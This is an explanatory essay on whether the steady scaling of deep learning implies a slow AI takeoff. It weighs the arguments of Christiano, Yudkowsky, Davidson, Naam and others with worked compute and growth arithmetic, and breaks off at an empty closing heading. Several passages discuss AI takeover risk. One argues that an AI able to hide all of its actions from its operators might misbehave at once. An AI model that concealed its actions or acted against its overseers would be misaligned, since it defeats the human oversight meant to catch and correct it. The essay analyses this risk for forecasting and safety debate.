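# Does the regularity of deep learning progress imply a slow AI takeoff?

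## What takeoff speed means and how the argument runs

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond any human's. Takeoff speed depends on how long that period lasts, not on when it begins. Someone may expect human-level AI next year and still think takeoff will last three decades.

The length of a takeoff matters because it limits how much time people have to react. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that a takeoff lasting years leaves time to watch progress and adapt governance to it, while one lasting weeks might be too fast for any government to follow. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, adds that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the country in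 front could probably impose its will on everyone else.

Forecasters still disagree about whether an "intelligence explosion" will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent.

One argument for a slow takeoff is based on how AI has improved so far. Deep learning, the technique behind today's leading systems, has advanced in step with training data, model size and computing power, all of which take time and money to expand. If AI improves only as fast as people can expand these inputs, it does not seem able to go from human-level to vastly superhuman overnight.

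### Measuring takeoff by the clock and by the economy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He sorted takeoffs by the time they need, and AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists his bands: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, minutes to days for a fast one. (Weeks fall through the gap.) Bostrom also offered a simple way to think about what sets the pace, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, states as an equation:

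rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort people or machines put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress speeds up whenever effort grows faster than difficulty. A system that can work on improving itself would add to the effort.

Timing a takeoff this way is difficult because its endpoints are hard to define. Cotra calls both "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) and "superintelligence" very slippery terms, and says it is hard to describe how superhuman a system is without naming feats it could achieve. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, avoided this problem by defining takeoff speed in terms of economic output. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year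 interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year means 100 percent. For comparison, an economy growing at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double.

AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, checked whether world output has ever grown abruptly enough to count as a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense. It looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a second, less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. A fast takeoff would therefore be the first such case in about five thousand years. That is some reason to expect a slow one, though estimates of ancient output are rough, and machines could not do the work of scientists at any time in that period.

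A "slow" takeoff in this sense is also faster than it sounds. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI can substitute perfectly for human labour and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles in a single year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times human output, raising the total from two units to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, or a little over 1 percent. Over those four years, AI growth alone nearly doubled the total, and ordinary human growth easily covers the remainder. The takeoff counts as slow because this four-year doubling comes first, even though AI goes from about 1 percent of the economy to three quarters of it in five years.

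Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions can also give different answers about the same events. Sarma and colleagues note that if capability rose sharply inside a laboratory before anyone deployed the results, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition even though world output had hardly changed. Although Christiano's definition has become a standard statement of "slow", he does not think there is much time. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

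Cotra proposes measuring takeoff speed by the pace of technological progress once AI has automated all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On a typical fast view, AI improves itself to far beyond human level within months, and centuries' worth of technology follows in months, weeks or days. On the view Cotra labels slow, the loop of AI improving AI has to include factories and other physical work, so the same transformation takes some years. She suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, with automated research making science modestly faster or merely sustaining a pace that would otherwise have slowed.

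From here on, a slow takeoff is one that lasts years or more, and a fast takeoff is one that lasts months or less. The slow category is broad, ranging from Christiano's few years to Bostrom's centuries.

### Why a continuous takeoff can still be fast

People often confuse how long takeoff lasts with whether progress departs from its earlier trend along the way. Progress is continuous if it stays on its existing trend, however steep that trend becomes. It is discontinuous if it suddenly jumps ahead by an amount that would have taken many years on the old trend.

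AI progress can be continuous and still fast. The blog essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that forecasts rapid progress without a sudden jump. He estimated that AI would need about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

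A takeoff can be just as smooth but much shorter. In an invented example, some measure of AI ability keeps doubling, and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The last four doublings before human level take about nine and a half, seven, five and four months, and the first one after it takes three. The first ten doublings past human level, a thousandfold gain, take a little over eleven months. This takeoff is fast in calendar time but still continuous, and anyone who had plotted the earlier doublings could have predicted the rest of the curve two years ahead.

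A takeoff could also be discontinuous and slow. For example, a new training method might bring AI to human level in a single release, fifteen years ahead of trend, after which progress returns to its old pace and takes another thirty years to reach far superhuman ability.

Regular progress in the past is evidence about whether takeoff will be continuous. Any conclusion about how long takeoff will take requires further premises about the inputs to AI progress.

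### Parameters, data and training compute

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called *parameters*, and the number of parameters is the model's size. During pretraining, the main phase of training a language model, the network processes a huge amount of text split into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

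*Loss* measures how bad a model's predictions are, so lower is better. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model can compress the information in text. Kaplan adds that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to do things like write code and solve science problems. How loss relates to useful abilities is a separate question.

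*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple rule gives a good estimate of it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count the operations per token. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, or four more. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is therefore

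C ≈ 6 × N × D

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a model named Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

or about 6 followed by 23 zeros. They had set out to match the compute budget of an earlier model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³, so the estimate is off by about 2 percent. For Gopher itself, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule comes out about an eighth too low. It leaves out some smaller costs, such as those that grow with the length of the text a model reads at once, and it is good enough for arguments about factors of ten.

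The rule also ties the three inputs together, because parameters and tokens together determine the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as the compute budget increases. A hundred times more compute then calls for a model ten times larger and ten times more text, so a shortage of text can limit the benefit of new chips.

Better methods also matter. *Algorithmic progress* is any improvement that makes it possible to reach the same performance with less training compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

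*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through algorithmic progress, so it measures hardware and methods on one scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models it this way. Repeating Chinchilla's training run with methods six times as efficient would use the same 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, but the effective compute would be about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP relative to the original methods. A single multiplier is a simplification, since some improvements increase efficiency more at larger scales, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

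### The argument in premises

With these terms the argument for a slow takeoff is short.

1. The capability of deep learning systems follows data, model size and compute in a regular way.
2. These inputs can grow only at a limited rate.
3. Nothing else can replace them quickly.
4. Therefore takeoff will be slow.

Premise 1 rests on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss to the three inputs. Kaplan and colleagues saw loss fall along smooth curves, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the decline as smooth and predictable. Premise 2 rests on chips, power and text being scarce. The argument depends heavily on premise 3, because better algorithms have been replacing raw compute all along.

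The argument also needs an assumption that the list leaves out, which is that far superhuman AI requires much more input than human-level AI. Without it, a limit on growth doesn't make takeoff slow, because the limit so far has allowed rapid growth. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If far superhuman AI requires a thousand times as much effective compute as human-level AI, hardware alone would cover the distance in four to five years at those rates. Adding algorithmic progress at Epoch AI's figure of sixfold a year shortens that to about two years. If the factor is only ten, the two together cover the distance in about eight months, which is a fast takeoff without any acceleration or jumps. Nobody knows which factor is right, so anyone who argues that regular progress implies a slow takeoff needs to estimate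 the distance as well as the growth rate.

Most critics dispute premise 1 or premise 3. Those who dispute premise 1 think important abilities can appear abruptly, at a scale nobody predicted, even while loss falls smoothly. If they are right, takeoff may be discontinuous. Those who dispute premise 3 can accept every scaling curve, but think AI systems that do AI research could improve algorithms so quickly that effective compute would grow rapidly on existing hardware. Takeoff would then be continuous but fast.

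The discussion below treats the objections to premises 1 and 3 separately, because evidence against one may not answer the other. For example, a proof that every ability improves smoothly with scale would fully answer the critics of premise 1, but a critic of premise 3 could accept it. Fewer people reject premise 2 outright, but the time a takeoff needs depends on how tight the limits on data and hardware turn out to be.

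## The case that takeoff will be gradual and slow

People who expect a slow takeoff often argue that the first version of almost any invention works badly or costs too much, and that people then improve it. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that powerful AI will arrive the same way.

### Why a worse version usually comes first

It is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. The worse version might be slower, less reliable or more expensive to run. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, and a system nearly as good as the best would be nearly as valuable, so someone will probably build the slightly worse system first. The same reasoning implies that this system will have a slightly worse predecessor, and so on back to today's AI.

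Christiano's second claim is that these predecessors would be extremely useful. His argument needs this claim because a long line of useless predecessors would not make takeoff slow. In his view, an AI a little short of incredible intelligence would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as an incredibly intelligent AI would bring. A slow takeoff in his sense therefore means that AI changes the world sooner, because the weaker systems change it too. His short post *Arguments about fast takeoff* traces most of the disagreement to differing views of what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He thinks his opponents see weaker systems as much less useful than he does.

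He applies the same argument to self-improvement. Before there is AI that speeds up AI research enormously, there should be AI that speeds it up a little. The feedback loop would then start weak and grow stronger, and people would have some time to notice it.

The argument can fail when physics rules out a worse version, and Christiano gives nuclear weapons as an example. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so nobody could work up to the atomic bomb through a series of slightly weaker bombs. Part of the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano was about whether intelligence has a similar gap.

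### How often technologies have jumped ahead

If worse versions normally come first, the history of technology should contain few sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* tracked measures of performance over time, such as the size of the largest ship or the power of explosives. When a new record departed from the trend, the investigation calculated how many years the old trend would have taken to reach it. For example, if the longest bridge span had been growing by 2 percent a year and a new bridge was 50 percent longer than the previous record, the old trend would have taken about twenty years to reach that length, so the bridge would count as a twenty-year discontinuity.

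Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 trends and found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress on the previous trend. They include the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Grace calls these discontinuities large, and robust in that they depend little on the method of measurement. Five more events were each worth between ten and a hundred years of progress.

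The count of 15 jumps in 37 trends is only a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain large discontinuities (AI Impacts, 2015, last updated 2021). *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate check of 50 technologies, 12 of which showed big jumps. If a third of those held up under closer study, 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8 percent, would have a large and robust discontinuity. The essay suggests that even 8 percent may be too high.

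To affect takeoff, the jump would also have to come at the right time. If 8 percent of technologies have one large jump in a century, and the jump is equally likely to come at any time, a given technology has a 0.4 percent chance of a large jump in any particular five-year period.

AI Impacts considers the chance of a discontinuity in AGI quite low, based on this history and assuming nothing special about the technology. It also reviews arguments that AGI is different from other technologies and finds them uncompelling, "but not decisively so". When the group wrote this, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, and by 2020 it had found three times as many. The larger number weakens the claim that such jumps are rare, although the figure for any particular five-year period would still be low if tripled.

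A bigger difficulty is that the study measures jumps in years of earlier progress, and AI's earlier progress has been very fast. At recent growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows roughly 24- to 36-fold a year. A single discovery that multiplied effective compute by a thousand would therefore put AI only about two years ahead of trend. A ten-year jump would require multiplying it by more than ten trillion. A leap in AI could shock everyone and still not be large enough to join the study's list of discontinuities.

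### Takeoff time as a distance divided by a speed

Tom Davidson built his 2023 model to estimate how long a continuous takeoff would last, which we can't learn from historical jumps. He called it a compute-centric framework because it treats effective compute as what determines what AI can do.

The calculation begins with his two levels of ability, AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs and AI that can do all of them. The next step is to estimate how much effective compute it takes to train an AI at each level. Call these amounts E₂₀ and E₁₀₀. The distance between them, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), is

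G = log₁₀(E₁₀₀ / E₂₀)

The speed, g, is how many orders of magnitude effective compute gains in a year. Bigger budgets, better chips and better algorithms all add to it. If the speed stays constant, the time to cross the gap is

T = G / g

Suppose full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation, a gap of four orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, closing the gap takes four years. If growth triples on the log scale, to three orders of magnitude a year, closing it takes 16 months.

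In practice, growth would probably speed up as AI crossed the gap, because AI that does part of the research brings the next improvement sooner. If growth rose steadily from one order of magnitude a year to three, it would average two, and the same four-order gap would take two years. Anyone defending a slow takeoff in these terms has to argue for a wide gap or weak feedback. At the recent growth rates given above, even a four-order gap would take a little under three years without feedback.

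*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson estimated this crossing would take three years. He put most of the probability on a takeoff of several years, whereas he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky expected days or months. He made the forecast in 2023, before companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had published figures on how much of their research AI does. It is best read as a careful guess, since nobody had observed AI at the end of this crossing.

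*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, which quotes that contrast, predicts that AI's work on its own improvement will have somewhat less effect than Davidson's model implies, and that the wait between human-level AI and superintelligence will be longer. Its main reason is that everything turns out to be harder and take longer than people think. That is a sensible rule for planning most projects, but it can't be used to estimate whether the delay would be six months or twenty years.

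### When the slowest step sets the pace

People who expect takeoff to last many years or decades usually think that some part of the work will be hard to speed up. If research needs several inputs, and more of one cannot make up for too little of another, the scarcest input limits how fast research can go.

Suppose that in a 100-day research project, researchers spend 60 days writing code and analysing results, and 40 days waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that writes code and analyses results ten times as fast would cut the project to 46 days, making research a little more than twice as fast. If the AI did this work instantly, the project would still take 40 days. A cleverer AI could shorten it further only by finding a way to run fewer or shorter experiments.

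Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the feedback from AI to AI research is far too weak for an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates from current data that this feedback would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

A฀feedback loop that weak would die out. If an improvement of one unit sped up research enough to produce a further 0.2 units, which then produced another 0.04, and so on, the total would be 1.25 units. If each improvement produced only a tenth as much again, the total would be about 1.11. To keep going, each improvement would have to produce another at least as large, which would require a loop at least five times as strong in the first case and ten times as strong in the second.

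Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sums up Naam's reasons. AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, and each gain in its ability speeds up research less than the last. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. In September Naam also saw no sign that progress was speeding up.

The third of these reasons fits well with the regularity of deep learning, because a smooth scaling curve can still show diminishing returns. If every equal step in performance takes ten times as much compute as the one before, progress stays predictable but becomes very expensive. Smith reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found a similar pattern in research spending, where each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. They concluded from an economic model that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to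 find.

However, Garicano and Imas found that progress had accelerated, as did METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in a November report on Anthropic. These findings put Naam's fourth reason in doubt within two months, but his other three reasons do not depend on it.

Naam (2026) has since added evidence on how AI performs outside benchmarks. METR measures AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they would take a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts of this horizon with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as the one Google observed. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, were more than 110 times as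 long as either company's.

These errors are large, but an error of a constant factor would delay AI progress without slowing its growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons doubled every four months, AI doing real work would reach any given level about 20 months after the forecast date. A slower growth rate would be much better evidence for a slow takeoff. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, but this record covers only four months at one company.

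Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. His estimate describes the loop as it was in 2026, so someone who believes in a fast takeoff could accept it and still argue that the loop will strengthen as AI learns to do longer pieces of research.

Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton, gives a reason to doubt that reply. In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated its work, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Narayanan answered that people were conflating several different things. A researcher can delegate a task to AI and still have to supervise it. A company can automate many tasks without automating the whole process, and even an automated process may not produce faster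 progress.

Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached roughly that point. According to Narayanan, they ship software moderately faster but still need human engineers, and the benefit to users remains unclear.

Narayanan expects the same in other intellectual work. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to an AI. They still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. This human part may shrink to a small share of the working day and still limit how fast the whole job gets done. He thinks people should want to keep this limit, because it keeps them involved at enough points to stay in control.

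Research may also have a problem that automation makes worse. Narayanan points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. Scientists can see immediately that they are producing more papers or experiments, but they can tell only in retrospect which ones mattered. If they all use similar AI models, their ideas may also grow more alike.

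It is unclear how well these comparisons apply to AI laboratories. A software company may gain little from shipping twice as many features if customers don't want them, but an AI laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train a model can measure the saving directly and use it in the next training run. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" some discontinuity intervenes, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. He doubts that even this would lead to superintelligence, because he expects the bottlenecks to lie outside the AI system.

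Ege Erdil also expects a longer timeline. In the debate hosted by Patel, his median date for full automation was 2040. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, agreed that their probabilities for an intelligence explosion before 2029 were not hugely different and that society needs a plan in either case.

### Christiano's view in 2026

Christiano's 2018 argument is about the order in which systems appear. A slightly worse AI could come two years or two weeks before a better one. The argument implies a slow takeoff only if these intervals are long, and Christiano now thinks they may be very short.

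He gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reported that he expects AI itself to accelerate progress. He told Patel the same month that there was a reasonable chance of AI "much better than humans at almost everything" within a year. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers proceeded at full speed. He wants the leading companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

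The mechanism Christiano describes has changed little since 2018. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him explaining that AI development is increasingly automated, which could rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of the labour involved. His earlier essay describes the same feedback loop, in which AI that helps a little with research comes before AI that helps a lot. The loop does not depend on a small group finding one secret breakthrough. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have outlined much the same world in 2016.

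The timing is a large exception. In 2018 Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the economy before superintelligence arrived. He now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, while the world economy is growing far too slowly to double in four years. He also thinks the transition is very unlikely to look smooth.

Even so, the one-in-three scenario might count as a slow takeoff by his old definition. Suppose superintelligence arrives in the first of four years, and world output grows by 3, 10, 30 and 40 percent as people and machines build factories and robots. Output slightly more than doubles over the four years. If it then doubles again in the fifth year alone, the takeoff is slow because the four-year doubling came first. The takeoff would be fast if they built factories so quickly that output doubled in the second year.

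## The case that important abilities can arrive in a jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the world economy to look fairly ordinary until shortly before AI overtakes humanity. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. On 14 September 2021 he went through Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* line by line in an online chat, then argued about it with him. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November.

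Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly powerful one, but he thinks it may come only hours before. He pointed out that someone had an almost-critical nuclear pile about an hour before the first critical one in Chicago. In the scenario he considers most likely, the economy grows by about 5 percent a year until a superintelligent AI suddenly kills everyone. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, holds broadly the same view. If they are right, a smooth fall in loss is little help in predicting when AI will gain a decisive ability.

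### From technology to impact

Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano was about how closely a system's impact follows its technology. Yudkowsky sees two uncertain steps between them, from technology to cognitive ability and from ability to effects on the world. In his view, a system with 95 percent of the final technology might therefore have less than 10 percent of the impact. For example, he could not think of any cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

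An AI's strategy could make the last step more abrupt, because a slight improvement in its ability to hide its actions could completely change its behaviour. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have good reason to behave, since its operators would probably catch it if it didn't. An AI that could hide everything might misbehave at once.

A week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations a second. By extending the trend in computing power, he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky said that Moravec predicted the growth in computing power correctly but was wrong about when AI would arrive, because the curve left out algorithms. Christiano replied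 that Moravec seemed to have expected human-level AI in about forty years, which was still a reasonable forecast. Even on that reading, Moravec could not tell from the curve whether AI would arrive with the expensive computer or the cheap one. Forecasters likewise cannot tell from a loss curve alone at what loss an important ability will appear.

Christiano's reply to the general argument is that usefulness also improves smoothly when many people are working on it. He predicted that coding assistants would start out nearly useless, improve steadily, and greatly speed up programming before any takeoff. They have developed roughly that way. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if they stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, so their progress is only mild evidence against him.

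There is also an economic reason to expect smooth progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the new guns would cost so much more. This argument holds only if manufacturers know about the threshold in advance, since otherwise they would have no reason to spend that much to reach it.

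The two men could quantify progress in the game of Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Christiano estimated that Go programs had previously gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. A successor to AlphaGo was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, which put Go programs about 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano reduced the lead to about ten years.

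Christiano attributed the jump in Go to the small number of people who had worked on the game before DeepMind. He expects far fewer jumps in crowded, well-funded fields, and he thinks AGI research will be one. In a later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky offered EfficientZero as a counterexample. The program reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, an advance in an area where DeepMind had already made a substantial effort. If large investment doesn't prevent jumps in games, it may not prevent them elsewhere. However, games bring in little money compared with general-purpose AI, and Christiano's argument is mainly about technologies that bring in a lot.

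### The argument from human evolution

Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but, as Yudkowsky observed, they can't build even a spaceship that gets a tenth of the way to the Moon. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he infers that a modest set of changes gave humans a huge range of new abilities. Brains that evolved to chip hand axes and outwit other humans can also design nuclear power plants. He concludes that some small changes to the design of a mind have enormous effects, and that AI developers might find one.

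The post *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* argues that the ability to generalise improves in jumps, and that takeoff begins when this ability passes a threshold. A small amount of extra work could therefore be enough to start takeoff.

AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and that it is unclear whether humans made a disproportionate leap by that measure. The things humans excel at, such as science and engineering, were side effects, which can change abruptly while the trait under selection changes gradually. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they should be able to build something humanlike but somewhat worse before they build something as capable as a person.

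AI Impacts also suggests that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets groups share what they learn. Similarly, a commenter on *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* argues that an animal learns a great deal during its life, but almost all of that knowledge dies with it. Human culture fixed this by letting knowledge build up over generations. The commenter adds that AI developers are not losing knowledge on that scale, so they have no similar gain to make.

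Yudkowsky agreed that people building AI have different aims from evolution, but he said this shows only that AI might develop smoothly. He asked what kind of AI would be general enough to double the world economy in four years and still unable to help build something better. The difference in aims weakens a reason to expect a jump, but any positive reason to expect smooth progress has to come from elsewhere, such as the history of other technologies.

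The two men also disagreed about what had changed in the brain. If humans are mainly chimpanzees with bigger brains, human evolution looks a lot like training a larger neural network. Yudkowsky said intelligence would be less frightening if that were true. He doubts it is, because elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours, and large dinosaurs could have grown big brains using a smaller share of their resources. He thinks hominids must have had better mental algorithms, which made extra brain tissue worth having.

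Christiano thinks that brain size, or changes closely tied to it, explains most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Brain growth had been accelerating among primates and birds long before humans appeared. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued that brain algorithms improved at some point after the dinosaurs, but not that a major improvement occurred between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require a major improvement that late, though he still expected many smaller changes to brain circuitry in that period.

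This concession matters because the argument relies on the similarity between chimpanzees and humans. If their common ancestor already had most of the important algorithms, the later evolution of human intelligence may have been largely a matter of scale. It also took millions of years, and nobody knows how many months of AI research that corresponds to.

### A threshold for self-improvement

Christiano argued in 2018 that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that in a feedback loop, a tiny difference can separate almost no effect from an enormous one. His example was a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads to an average of k neutrons in the next generation. If the reaction starts with N₀ neutrons, the number after n generations is

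Nₙ = N₀ × kⁿ

With k at 0.999, the number falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations. Raising k by 0.2 percent, to 1.001, makes it grow about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations.

In AI research, k would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible, and Naam's estimate amounts to a k of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. As long as k is below one, the loop multiplies the original improvement by 1 / (1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k rises gradually, people should therefore see AI multiplying its own progress several times over before the loop can sustain itself. They might have years to react or only weeks, depending on how quickly k rises.

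In the second conversation, Christiano suggested asking how long an AI would need to improve itself to an extreme level without human help. He guessed that this time might halve every year. At that rate, an AI that needs two hours would arrive about 13 years after one that needs two years, so the slower AI would have finished improving itself long before the faster one existed.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect the time to fall smoothly. He thinks an AI below some level would never get there, however long it ran, and that one slightly above that level might get there fast. Cotra summed up the disagreement as one about how long the time will be when it first becomes finite. Christiano expects it to be long, and Yudkowsky expects it to be short. Neither had a measurement to cite, because no AI in 2021 could improve itself without people.

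AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. It would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of AI research predicted very fast growth. Christiano's account also allows for a short takeoff. In the most extreme case he found plausible, AI output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, and then the next doublings take six months, three months, and so on. If that pattern continued, all these shorter doublings would take a year in total, without AI having to cross any threshold.

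### A more efficient kind of AI

The regularity of deep learning may also be limited to current methods. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argued in 2025 that large language models will never reach superintelligence. He expects someone to discover a different, much more efficient kind of AI that will.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a fairly uniform learning system that starts out knowing almost nothing, and its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. The same design has let people invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have many theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a simulation that can do what it does. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

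He guesses that training a human-level AI of this kind would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute is about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. He also thinks that once the new method first looks relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be low, so takeoff would be fast even if the AI did none of the research.

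Byrnes expects such a short gap because language models get much of their ability by imitating human writing, while a brainlike AI would have to work things out for itself. Reaching human level would be hard, but a system that could do so could probably improve further. If it got stuck, researchers could draw on a huge literature about the brain.

Christiano's usual answer is that new methods start out worse than old ones. The Wright brothers' aeroplane needed years of improvement before it mattered much, and the improvements attracted more people and money. In the second conversation he applied this to AI, estimating that a well-tuned LSTM, an older type of neural network, needed only about three times as much compute as a *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, to perform equally well. At recent rates of progress in effective compute, a threefold gain takes about four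 months. Yudkowsky doubted the estimate, and the advantage may be greater at larger scales. Even so, it is far smaller than the advantage Byrnes has in mind.

That comparison can't show that no better algorithm exists. Rob Bensinger, who also works at MIRI, made this point in a later exchange with Yudkowsky and Christiano. Whether some very different algorithm can do human-level science with few resources is a fact about the physical world and doesn't depend on how much impact innovations usually have. The history of innovation is still useful for estimating how likely people are to find such an algorithm soon and how polished their first version will be. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money, with exceptions that include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.

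He also predicted that language models would remain ordinary research tools, more like search engines than independent researchers. This looks doubtful given how much research AI companies have since handed over to them. But language models could still fall short of superintelligence, and in that case his argument about the cortex would be unaffected.

### The Olympiad bet

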